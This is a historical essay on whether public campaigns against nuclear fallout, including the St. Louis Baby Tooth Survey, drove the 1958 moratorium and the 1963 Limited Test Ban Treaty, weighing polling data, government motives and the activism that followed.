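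A congressman asked Warren what he would expect to see in 250,000 Utah children who might have received 4.4 rads to the thyroid. Warren replied that it would be hard to find any effect. On the British estimate, nearly 40 of those children would develop thyroid cancer, perhaps ten or twenty years later and in different towns. Warren could well have been right that nobody would notice these cases, even if the critics were right that they would occur.

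Most experts now accept the proportional rule, which supports the campaigners' view that radiation has no safe threshold. But their opponents had a point that the doses from fallout were small. John Foster, who ran the AEC's weapons laboratory at Livermore, told the Senate that exposure to past fallout was comparable to living a few hundred feet higher above sea level, where cosmic rays are slightly stronger. MacMahon was also cautious about applying his results to fallout. He said that Sternglass, who had applied them, had not convinced him but might eventually prove correct.

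### The Baby Tooth Survey

A month after the petition was drafted, Commoner wrote to Pauling about starting a group in St. Louis to give the public the facts about fallout "so that people can decide for themselves". The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information formed in the spring of 1958. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, its 185 charter members included 93 women and 36 doctors. That year the US Public Health Service published measurements of strontium-90 in milk from five cities, and St. Louis had the highest level.

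In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that countries collect children's baby teeth. Until then researchers had mostly measured strontium-90 in bones from autopsies, which were scarce and haphazardly sampled. Children lose their baby teeth naturally. The crown of a baby tooth forms around the time of birth and then hardly changes, so it records how much strontium the child took in at that age. The St. Louis committee adopted the idea in December.

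Louise Reiss, a physician with the city health department, directed the collection for its first two years. Women volunteers did most of the work. They handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and each child who sent in a tooth got a badge reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The spring drive of 1960 brought in 10,000 teeth in a single month, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's own booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*. Some children's letters arrived addressed only to "Tooth Fairy, St. Louis". By 1970, when the grants ended, the committee had nearly 320,000 teeth, according to Hevesi (2011), *Dr. Louise Reiss, Who Helped Ban Atomic Testing, Dies at 90*.

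Each tooth went into a numbered envelope with a card listing the donor's details. A volunteer dentist examined it and noted any decay or fillings. The organisers sorted the teeth by type, the child's date and place of birth, and whether the child had been breast-fed or bottle-fed. Chemists could not measure a single tooth accurately, so they pooled similar teeth, crushed them to powder, dissolved it, and measured the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. The first batches went to a commercial laboratory in New Jersey. Harold Rosenthal did the measuring at Washington University's laboratory, which began work in 1961. Its radiation counter was shielded with steel from a First World War battleship, made before there was any fallout to contaminate it.

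The federal government paid for much of this. The dental branch of the National Institutes of Health approved a $197,454 grant for the laboratory, whose measurements campaigners would use against another federal agency.

Reiss published the survey's first results, from 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960, in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (*Science*, November 1961). Her main conclusion was that teeth took up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio as bone did, and that a city could collect enough teeth to monitor its children. The results also showed that strontium-90 had increased, from 0.188 strontium units in incisors from bottle-fed children born in late 1951 to 0.588 in those from children born in late 1954 (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021, *I gave my baby tooth to science*).

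That is a threefold rise, but people usually quote a much larger one. The various figures differ mostly because they compare children born in different years:

| Rise in strontium-90 | Children compared | When the figure appeared | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 3-fold | born late 1951 and late 1954 | November 1961 | Alvarez and Mangano |
| 7-fold | born 1951 and 1957 | 1963 | Alvarez and Mangano |
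| 16-fold | "past five years" | April 1963, in a SANE advertisement | Engineering & Science |
| 30-fold | since 1951 | 1963, in an announcement by the survey | Missouri Encyclopedia |
| 20- to 80-fold | born 1950 and 1963 | 1969 | Alvarez and Mangano |
| 50-fold | born 1950 and 1963 | after the treaty | Hevesi |

The 50-fold figure seems about right. In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, Rosenthal reported that strontium-90 in incisors peaked at 10.6 units for children born in late 1963 and early 1964, 56 times Reiss's figure for 1951. But children lose their incisors at about seven, so those born in 1963 kept theirs until about 1970, and nobody could have shown Kennedy a measurement of them.

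The sources of the two largest figures from 1963 are harder to identify. In Rosenthal's later data, children born in 1957 had about 15 times the 1951 level, so SANE's 16-fold figure may have fairly described teeth from the 1950s, though "past five years" made the rise sound more recent. Even children born in 1958 had only about 18 times the 1951 level, so the 30-fold figure must have come from some other kind of sample or from a projection.

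Projections were possible because tooth levels followed milk levels closely. Rosenthal calculated that 32 per cent of an incisor's crown forms before birth and 68 per cent afterwards. He took a pregnant woman's diet to have 1.6 times the strontium level of milk, with 18 per cent of that level reaching the fetus. For a bottle-fed baby, the diet was simply milk, and he estimated that 80 per cent of its level reached the tooth. The level in an incisor, as a fraction of the level in milk, is then

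0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 1.0 × 0.8 ≈ 0.64.

Rosenthal estimated the strontium-90 in a baby's incisors by multiplying the average level in milk during the baby's birth year by 0.63, so ten units in milk would mean about six in the teeth. The measurements from the teeth fitted a straight line.

Similar studies in other countries showed the same pattern. For example, *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Northern Finland from Children* (Rytomaa, 1972) found a sharp increase in strontium-90 among children born in 1962 and 1963. In St. Louis, the treaty at least brought the decline in children's teeth that parents had wanted, with children born in 1968 having half the level of those born five years earlier.

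None of this showed whether the strontium had made anyone ill. The organisers had wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years but couldn't measure single teeth well enough to do it. In 2001 Washington University staff found tens of thousands of untested teeth in an old ammunition bunker and gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a research group critical of nuclear power. The group compared 20 teeth from men who had died of cancer by age 50 with 40 from healthy men, and found more than twice as much strontium-90 in the teeth of the men who had died.

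This result deserves little weight because the sample is tiny, no one has replicated it, and the difference is surprisingly large given that other researchers estimate only a small added risk from fallout. Mangano (2011), the group's director, calls its findings "not yet conclusive" in *Incisors in the heartland*. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* study is now following surviving donors into later life. It began with a grant to examine 1,000 teeth, mainly for toxic metals, and its partners at the Radiation and Public Health Project plan to analyse strontium-90 and disease.

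### Did the teeth persuade Kennedy?

The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to both Eisenhower's halt to testing and Kennedy's treaty. But it can't have contributed to the halt, which began in November 1958, a month before the survey started.

A famous story has Kennedy telephoning Louise Reiss at home. The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* dates the call to 1961 and says her son answered. The son's recollection appears to be the only source. It may well be accurate, but if Kennedy learned about the teeth in late 1961, he still went ahead with atmospheric tests the next year.

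Alvarez and Mangano say that the results also went to Wiesner, who discussed them with the president. This is credible, and Kennedy did care about fallout. They quote an account in which an adviser told him that rain brought fallout down, and he looked out of the window at the rain and said nothing for several minutes. But his concern doesn't show that he knew of the Baby Tooth Survey. Milk measurements showed much sooner what children were taking in. In August 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Relevant Information* reported official measurements showing that strontium-90 in American milk had doubled in a year, while the published tooth results still stopped with children born in 1957.

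The usual account also includes Louise's husband, Eric Reiss, presenting the tooth findings to the Senate before the treaty. Hevesi dates this to June 1963, two months before the signing. Reiss and his colleagues submitted a statement to a subcommittee of the Joint Committee, which had members from both houses. That statement is dated 21 August, after the three governments had signed the treaty but before the Senate approved it.

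Its main subject was iodine-131 near the Nevada test site. Blumenthal, Commoner and colleagues (1963), including Reiss, argued that the AEC had measured radiation outside the body but neglected what children took in from milk. They calculated that children in Washington County, Utah, which includes St George, had received thyroid doses of up to 100 rads or more on at least seven occasions since 1952. A warning not to drink fresh local milk would have prevented most of the exposure. When the committee's executive director asked Reiss why he relied on calculations, he replied that the heart of the problem was "why were no measurements made or reported publicly" by the officials responsible.

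The St. Louis group said it had already given Congress extensive testimony on worldwide fallout, so someone may have presented the teeth at an earlier hearing. In August, though, Reiss made a different argument. His group said that at least seven underground tests had leaked, causing local contamination comparable to that from atmospheric tests. This was awkward for the treaty's supporters because the treaty allowed underground tests to continue.

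Kennedy (1963) presented the treaty to the country on 26 July 1963 in his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Fallout was the second of his four reasons for it, after reduced tension with the Soviet Union and before the spread of nuclear weapons and the arms race. On fallout he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". He did not mention teeth or strontium-90, although bone cancer and leukaemia were the diseases people feared it would cause.

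Kennedy also made an argument that listeners could accept even if they believed the AEC's reassuring average doses. He accepted that the number of victims might seem "statistically small to some" compared with natural hazards. But he said that fallout was not a natural hazard, and that the loss of even one life or the malformation of even one baby should concern everyone. Campaigners had spent six years trying to get people to think about fallout this way, and their influence is easier to see in that passage than in any particular measurement.

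### Letters to the Senate

Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. He told aides that getting the treaty through would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Commoner thought the campaigners had won the treaty. He recalled decades later that parents had flooded the Senate with letters, and that senators were impressed by how much these parents knew, since they could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous. If he was right, the survey mattered less for its results than for teaching people about fallout through the hundreds of thousands of forms that children took home.

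The debate only partly supports him. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Newsletter*, reports that the main hearings revolved around three questions, none of them about health: whether to make such a treaty with the Soviet Union at all, whether the Soviet Union was ahead in some important weapon, and whether the United States needed more atmospheric tests. But politicians may discuss missiles in a hearing while thinking about letters from constituents. Senator Robert Byrd asked Foster whether he would disregard public fears of fallout entirely if he were a senator with his scientific knowledge. Foster said yes, but admitted that it would be a very difficult position to put himself into.

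The White House also helped to organise the public support. Kennedy set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, and Cousins planned its campaign with him and with congressional leaders. Some of the pressure on the Senate in the summer of 1963 therefore came from a president who had already decided to back the treaty, so it isn't evidence that the public persuaded him.

The campaigners plausibly influenced what the United States was willing to offer. Eisenhower had refused a moratorium in 1954. By 1959, after Pauling's petition and SANE's first advertisements, he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were proposing a limited ban, and Kennedy and Macmillan proposed one again in 1961 and 1962. It is much harder to credit the campaigners with the Soviet decision to accept in 1963, because Khrushchev didn't depend on American voters.

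## The case that governments stopped for their own reasons

Khrushchev and Kennedy both had reasons other than public pressure to accept a treaty in 1963. According to Wittner's critics, governments limited their tests when a limit suited them and resumed when it no longer did. Much of the evidence comes from American records. Burr and Montford (2003) published or reprinted 65 of them in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. Polls from the period also support the critics, because most Americans wanted to continue testing unless the Soviet Union also stopped.

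### The 1958 moratorium

In 1954 Eisenhower's advisers turned down a moratorium because they still had bombs to test. By 1958 the administration had less reason to refuse one. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, a dissertation on public opinion and arms control, points out that the United States had shown by 1957 that it could test large devices underground, so giving up tests in the air would do less harm to weapons work. Strauss, who had fought a ban from inside the AEC, stepped down in mid-1958. Eisenhower also had a new source of advice, his Science Advisory Committee, whose members thought a ban could be verified.

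The change of advisers mattered because Eisenhower had already wanted a pause. In June 1957 he was inclined to accept a Soviet proposal to stop testing for two or three years, but AEC scientists convinced him that they needed more tests to develop a cleaner bomb and battlefield weapons for Europe.

The Soviet Union at first tied a test ban to a wider disarmament agreement, according to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections. At the end of March 1958 it announced that it would stop testing on its own, which embarrassed Washington. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. All three nuclear powers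 then fired last-minute tests before talks opened on 31 October.

Eisenhower also hoped to gain intelligence by using inspections to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, finds that American officials from Eisenhower's time onwards regarded a full ban as vital to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

Even so, the critics have the most trouble explaining the 1958 moratorium. The Defense Department, the AEC and the British government all opposed it, and they would presumably have won if military need had decided the matter. Graham cites two earlier studies which concluded that foreign opinion had persuaded the State Department to support it. The strategic changes that let Eisenhower risk a pause don't fully explain why he wanted one.

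Jacobson and Stein (1966) interviewed Eisenhower and most of the American scientists who took part for *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*. They describe a government that felt it could not do without nuclear weapons but disliked depending on them, partly because they had made the United States itself so vulnerable. Security may therefore explain part of the restraint, since a president could want to control the weapons without any pressure from protesters.

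By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had nearly agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. That left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for the leaders to settle at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of a deal disappeared even though public feeling about fallout had not changed.

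### Why outrage did not stop the Soviet tests

Khrushchev ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin and under pressure from his own military. The Soviet Union then carried out 50 atmospheric tests in about 60 days, by Graham's count. A programme of that size takes months to prepare, so preparations must have been under way while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating.

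Although the tests were public knowledge, people in different countries disagreed about who was to blame. Gallup asked that month whether recent American actions had contributed to the Soviet decision. In three American cities, 5 per cent of people thought the United States was considerably to blame, compared with 16 per cent in Britain and 26 per cent in New Delhi.

Those who did blame Khrushchev could do little to him. Soviet citizens could not vote him out, and they had no group like SANE to buy newspaper advertisements. Foreigners could protest, but he had evidently decided that Berlin and the demands of his generals mattered more.

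In the United States, anger at the Soviet tests turned into support for American ones. When Kennedy resumed underground testing in mid-September, 89 per cent of Minnesotans approved. This is a discouraging precedent for informal enforcement, because the public responded to the Soviet breach by no longer holding its own government to restraint.

Kennedy did hold off on testing in the atmosphere until the spring of 1962. If Adrian Fisher was right that pickets helped to delay the American tests, then protest gained several months in Washington, which it could not do in Moscow. That difference between an open society and a closed one was real but small. Kennedy still went ahead with the tests, as the weapons laboratories, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs were pressing him to do.

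The tests seem to have done Kennedy little political harm. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reproduces Gallup's ratings, which show his approval at 77 per cent in early April 1962 and 71 per cent at the start of June. His approval kept falling until October, so the tests may have had little to do with the decline. In July, Gallup asked people what criticisms of Kennedy they heard most often. Federal spending came first with 13 per cent, and nuclear testing was not among the named answers.

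A voluntary limit can therefore put an open society at a disadvantage, because its government faces criticism for preparing to test while its rival can prepare in secret. The Soviet leaders' 1958 announcement shows that they cared about foreign opinion when they gave up little by doing so, but they ignored it when they had a strong military reason to test.

### Inspections, Cuba and China

Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted a ban on all tests, but they failed to get one because they could not agree on inspections. *Comprehensive Test Ban* (posted in 2025), a formerly classified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explains that seismic signals alone could not show whether many underground events were earthquakes or explosions. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to some of the sites each year. The Soviet Union said each country's own instruments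 were enough.

The American negotiators started by asking for 20 inspections a year, meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again at the end of 1962. By then the Americans treated eight to ten as sufficient, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

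A little more public pressure probably would not have closed a gap of two or three inspections, because Khrushchev didn't want any inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy also lacked support in the Senate, where a comprehensive treaty was ten votes short by a private count in 1963. The campaign against fallout could do little about either problem, since underground tests normally released very little fallout.

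The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach some agreement, but it's less clear that it did the same for the public. In two Illinois communities, the share of people who had thought about "the atomic bomb or fallout" in the past week rose from about 28 per cent that spring to 65 per cent during the crisis. But the fear passed quickly, and by April 1963 only 24 per cent of Americans expected a world war within five years, down from 53 per cent in September 1961. Graham finds little evidence that the crisis changed what people thought about a test ban. If fear of war helped to produce the treaty, it was probably the two leaders' fear rather than the public's.

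Kennedy's other great worry was the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he told reporters that by the 1970s a president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. China concerned him most. His advisers hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing to stop its programme, or at least isolate China if it refused. They also discussed military action. Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would consider acting jointly against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

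The Soviet government was more worried about West Germany. It feared that the West Germans would build their own bomb, or get access to one through an American plan for a nuclear fleet shared with European allies. It was also in a dispute with China, and a treaty that China rejected would be useful in that dispute.

Some of Kennedy's advisers thought the treaty was worth trying but doubted it would do much about proliferation, since a new nuclear power could develop its weapons underground. Khrushchev refused to consider a limited ban until late spring 1963, but in July the three governments agreed on one within two weeks. It required no inspectors and let all three go on developing weapons underground.

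These motives are well documented, and together they could explain the treaty without the campaigners. But Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to expose China as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". Refusing to sign would embarrass China only if people around the world already objected to fallout. Khrushchev may have acted entirely out of self-interest, but public feeling was part of what made the treaty useful to him.

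### What Americans told the pollsters

Graham collected 42 national and 18 state polls on testing. The answers look erratic until one separates the question of whether the United States should stop testing from the question of whether both sides should.

| When and where | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954, national | Call off the remaining hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
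| March 1955, national | Continue hydrogen bomb tests, or "stop them now"? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
| March 1955, the 80% who said continue | Would an agreement by all countries, including Russia, to stop be a good idea? | 62% good idea |
| Spring 1958, Minnesota | Hold this year's Pacific tests, or cancel them after Russia's call for a halt? | 62% hold, 24% cancel |
| March 1960, Minnesota | Is it a good or poor idea to start testing again this year? | 51% poor, 28% good |
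| September 1961, Minnesota | Approve of testing again after Russia did? | 89% approve |
| November 1961, Iowa | Resume tests in the atmosphere? | 55% yes, 32% no |
| April 1962, Iowa | The same | 61% yes, 23% no |
| August 1963, national, those who had heard of the treaty | Should the Senate approve it? | 63% yes, 17% no |

The two questions from March 1955 are the most useful because pollsters put them to the same people. Fifteen per cent wanted the United States to stop testing in any case. Another 50 per cent (62 per cent of 80 per cent) wanted to continue but would accept a joint halt. Only 27 per cent opposed both, and the rest had no opinion. Within a year of Bravo, about two-thirds of Americans favoured a mutual ban, but more than three-quarters opposed stopping alone.

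Public support for a halt rose and fell with what the governments were doing. The 1960 Minnesota poll is the only one Graham collected in which a majority opposed American tests, and it was taken when neither superpower was testing. By the summer of 1961, before the Soviet Union resumed testing, most people again supported American tests. Graham argues that people consistently wanted to match the Soviet Union. This is a better explanation than Rosi's view that opinion was volatile, though Rosi's earlier work on these polls influenced later historians.

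Few people thought of testing as a leading problem unless a pollster raised it. Gallup asked Americans four times in 1959 to name the most important problem facing the country, and nuclear testing got 1 per cent in three of the polls and 3 per cent in the other. Interest looked higher when pollsters offered a list of topics. In March 1955, 46 per cent said they took a great deal of interest in the hydrogen bomb tests, more than said so about German rearmament. But even in the 1956 election, when the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, had made testing an issue, only 17 per cent of Minnesotans called it a major one.

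Fallout also had less influence on people's views than the campaigners supposed. In April 1957, 52 per cent of Americans thought it was a real danger, but in November 1961, 61 per cent did not think there was enough in the air to be a danger at that time. Depending on the poll, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave fallout as a reason to stop testing or support a treaty.

One comparison particularly weakens the idea that worry about fallout created the support for a ban. In the April 1957 poll, 52 per cent thought fallout was dangerous and at least 60 per cent favoured a joint ban. If the two views had been unrelated, at least 31 per cent of people would have held both (0.52 × 0.60). Graham's figure is 29 per cent. On these numbers, people who thought fallout was dangerous were no more likely than anyone else to support a joint ban.

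Graham still thinks public opinion influenced the treaty a good deal, but through broad support for a mutual agreement. In his view, Stevenson and the peace groups did harm by talking about fallout and asking for an American halt, because they hid how popular a treaty with the Soviet Union would be. Stevenson let Eisenhower present him as someone who would stop testing even if the Soviet Union did not. Kennedy, who also didn't know about the broader support, settled for a limited treaty, and several of his advisers believed he later regretted it.

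This argument has two problems. Support for a joint ban was already at 65 per cent in 1955, so it can't by itself explain why Eisenhower acted in 1958 or Kennedy in 1963. And a better-informed Kennedy would still have needed Khrushchev to let inspectors in.

The polls also don't measure how hard the minority who wanted an American halt pushed for it. Graham himself credits public pressure with several concessions after Bravo, including Eisenhower's promise not to build bigger hydrogen bombs and his agreement to scientific studies of fallout. So the polls show that most Americans didn't demand an end to testing, but campaigners could still have made testing more troublesome for the government.

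### How the White House won over the Senate

The citizens' committee was only part of Kennedy's campaign to get the treaty through the Senate. He dealt with the military first. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead, and their open opposition would have defeated the treaty. After Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worked to persuade them, the Chiefs agreed to support the treaty on condition that the United States increase its underground testing, stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, and improve its ability to detect Soviet tests.

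The administration kept tight control of the Moscow talks and did not consult Congress during them. Once Harriman had a text, the administration turned to winning votes. It encouraged senators to attend the signing in Moscow and kept Stevenson, by then Kennedy's ambassador to the United Nations, at home. Kennedy also lobbied doubtful Republicans.

At this point pollsters, including Kennedy's own, Louis Harris, began asking about a treaty that both sides would sign, and they found strong support. About 23 senators regularly voted against Kennedy on related matters, and if a dozen more had joined them, they could have defeated the treaty. Graham argues that the polls convinced potential opponents that they had nothing to gain from a fight.

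Most Americans had favoured a mutual ban for eight years, so Kennedy did not manufacture this support. But many still had no view of this particular treaty. In Gallup's August poll, 77 per cent had heard of it and 63 per cent of those wanted the Senate to approve it, or about half of all adults (0.77 × 0.63 ≈ 0.49). The White House still had many people to persuade, and it also had to show senators the support that already existed.

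Educated Americans followed the government's lead more clearly. Graham finds that they were keener on testing than the general public until Eisenhower began to speak in favour of a ban in 1957, and then became more favourable to a treaty than everyone else. Officials tend to hear from educated and politically active people, so an administration that thinks it is responding to them may be hearing its own policy repeated back.

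The treaty was a modest political asset for Kennedy. When pollsters asked Minnesotans in August 1963 what would win him votes the next year, 10 per cent mentioned the treaty, and only 1 per cent thought it would cost him any. Eighteen per cent thought civil rights would help him and 30 per cent thought it would hurt. The pollsters also asked why the Soviet Union had agreed to sign. Fear of China was the most common answer, at 28 per cent, while 2 per cent cited concern about fallout.

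### An arms agreement that also limited pollution

In *Political Fallout* (2020), the historian Toshihiro Higuchi takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that governments treated testing as a matter of national security throughout, but argues that the dispute over fallout changed what they could do in the name of security. In his account, scientists, officials and citizens fought over how much risk was acceptable until contaminating the whole world was no longer acceptable.

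Higuchi's account starts with experts. In June 1956, official scientific committees in the United States and Britain published reports on fallout. Both were fairly reassuring about genetic damage, but they disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90. This disagreement gave supporters of arms control on both sides of the Atlantic a good argument for suspending tests as a precaution. Experts also clashed on the UN's scientific committee, where Japanese and Soviet scientists challenged the reassuring conclusions that the Americans and British wanted.

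Supporters of testing adapted by talking about pollution themselves and promising a "clean bomb" that would produce little fallout. Later they developed underground testing, which would contain fallout without ending tests. During the moratorium, citizens and scientists in places such as Minnesota and Wales found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that their safety claims had a weak scientific basis. Higuchi argues that the resulting loss of trust, together with underground testing, led the American and British governments to seek a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Soviet weapons scientists also had misgivings about fallout and worked on underground methods too.

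If he is right, public pressure helped cause the technical change that the critics treat as an alternative explanation. Governments could easily give up atmospheric tests in 1963 because they had learned to test underground, and they had learned to do so partly because people objected to fallout. The Wilson Center's *Political Fallout*, an announcement of a talk by Higuchi, presents the treaty as one of the first international agreements on a human-caused global environmental problem.

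*Roundtable on Toshihiro Higuchi* (Holloway, Dorsey and colleagues, 2024) describes Higuchi's book as showing the treaty "in a wholly new light", after decades in which most scholars studied it as part of the superpower rivalry. Seeing the treaty as environmental doesn't rule out the older explanation, though. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Kennedy's advisers had hoped for roughly that result.

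A ban on atmospheric tests removed most of the fallout, but it was also the only kind the two sides could check without inspectors. A government that cared only about public health and one that cared only about verification could both have proposed it, so the treaty's text doesn't show how much weight Higuchi's explanation deserves. Higuchi's stronger evidence is the earlier history of underground testing, although engineers also had other reasons to test underground, such as hiding their work from foreign air samplers.

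### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The American side is well documented. The State Department's *List of Documents* for the Kennedy years includes, for example, a record of a March 1961 meeting at which the secretaries of state and defence, Wiesner and others discussed how to get the Soviet Union to agree to a ban. Such records are better evidence of motive than speeches, because the officials were not addressing the public. Even so, an adviser who wanted a ban for moral reasons might have used strategic arguments to persuade his colleagues.

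The most valuable missing evidence is the minutes of the Soviet leadership's discussions. Those from before September 1961 would show whether anyone expected foreign anger, and how much harm they thought it would do. Those from the spring and summer of 1963 would show why Khrushchev dropped his objection to a limited ban. If he and his colleagues talked about China, West Germany and their progress in underground testing, the critics would have a much stronger case. If they also worried about contaminated milk, or about how the neutral countries saw them, Higuchi would be closer to the truth.

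The files of the Soviet weapons laboratories could provide a more direct test of his argument. They should show when work on underground testing began and whether the scientists who asked for it gave fallout as the reason.

In Washington, the best remaining test is to find out when doubtful senators decided to support the treaty, using the White House's counts of likely votes and the mail that senators kept. If they decided before the polls appeared and the citizens' committee began its work, the Chiefs' conditions probably persuaded them. If they decided afterwards, as the letters arrived, Commoner's recollection of well-informed parents flooding the Senate would be more credible.

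## The case that the public policed fallout and not testing

After signing the 1963 treaty, the three governments stopped testing in the air but continued underground. People who opposed nuclear testing itself still had reason to protest, but in the United States most of them stopped. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes how fast the movement fell apart. His account is the main support for the view that the public enforced a limit on fallout but not on testing itself.

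### What happened to the campaigners

The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the union disbanded. American magazines ran far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. At its July 1966 meeting, SANE's board discussed disarmament, nuclear tests and proliferation together as item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Boyer also cites polls in which the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent by 1965.

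These polls were about war, though. When Gallup asked a similar question in 1959, no more than 3 per cent named nuclear testing, so by that measure there was little concern about testing that could fall after 1963. Organised activity did collapse after that year, as did a general fear of nuclear war that fallout had helped to keep in the news.

Each side conducted about two-thirds of its tests after the treaty. The totals below match those of the Hoover Institution.

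| | To the end of 1962 | 1963 | From 1964 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 47 | 683 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 0 | 494 | 715 |

Boyer points out that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is accurate but a little unfair, since the moratorium took up nearly three of the earlier five years. Testing still increased if we compare only periods of regular testing, from an average of about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 to about 46 a year from 1964 to 1968. Some of the underground bombs were 50 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist at MIT, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

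The later test counts are evidence against the idea that public attention controlled the pace of testing. American tests fell from 56 in 1968 to about 15 in 1979, when hardly anyone was protesting against them. A huge movement against nuclear weapons appeared in the early 1980s, but the United States kept testing 14 to 18 times a year. The weapons programme's own needs and budgets probably explain the pace better.

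### Why attention fell

Boyer rejects two popular explanations for the campaign's decline. One is the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's idea of "psychic numbing", in which people deaden their feelings about a threat too large to face. The other is the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both should have had as much effect in 1958, when the campaign was growing, as in 1968, so neither can explain why it declined.

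Boyer's own explanations begin with the treaty, which made people feel safer. More agreements followed, on weapons in space, proliferation and missiles. Boyer thinks these did little to slow the arms race, but he concedes that people had some reason to fear war less once relations with the Soviet Union improved.

Nuclear weapons had also gone out of sight. Open-air tests had put mushroom clouds on television and made parents worry about fallout in food. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled, and so we scarcely think of them". People may scarcely think of AI training for the same reason, since it takes place inside data centres.

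Two other influences made the bomb seem less alarming. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, constantly promoted nuclear power, and 37 plants were running by 1973. Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, and its central theory, deterrence, held that the purpose of nuclear weapons was to prevent their use.

The Vietnam War also competed for public attention. In 1969, 63 per cent of Americans listed the war among the country's two or three most important problems, and 2 per cent listed the danger of nuclear war. Many young activists had lost patience with SANE, which had expelled communists and preferred newspaper advertisements to marches. Those who went to organise in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

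Vietnam can't explain the whole decline, because the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major escalation of February 1965. But Vietnam had already started to draw people away by then. In the autumn of 1963, a University of Wisconsin student group founded to oppose nuclear testing dropped the subject to organise a rally about Vietnam.

The treaty ended fallout and made war feel less likely at the same time, so these two effects are harder to separate, but the early 1980s help. Boyer's later essay collection *Fallout* (1998) describes how fear of nuclear war gripped the country during President Reagan's first term and produced the freeze campaign, a grassroots movement to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. No country was testing in the open air by then, so people could become very frightened of a nuclear danger they could not see or taste.

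The freeze campaign narrows the third view without refuting it. Fear of war turned people against the weapons, and they opposed tests as one part of the arms race, whereas fallout had turned people against the tests themselves, including some who had no objection to the bomb. Once fallout was no longer a grievance, opponents of testing had to rely on people who cared about arms control. Boyer also softened his claim of apathy in his later book, writing that interest in the nuclear threat had "somewhat diminished" after 1963 without disappearing.

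### France and China leave the atmosphere

The campaign against French tests in the Pacific fits the third view well. France did not join the 1963 treaty, and Arms Control Wonk counts 50 French tests in the atmosphere, all of them over colonial possessions. From 1966 France held these tests at two atolls in French Polynesia. In 1973 Australian trade unions refused to handle French ships and mail, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board.

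That May both countries sued France at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states. Australia asked the Court to declare further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific unlawful, and New Zealand complained of tests that produced radioactive fallout. In June the Court told France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that would drop fallout on either country while it considered the case. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, sent no lawyers, and tested again that summer.

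A year later the office of France's new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that the country would be ready to move its tests underground after the 1974 series. In December 1974 the Court ruled, by nine votes to six, that public statements of this kind legally bound France, so the dispute was over. It never decided whether atmospheric testing was illegal.

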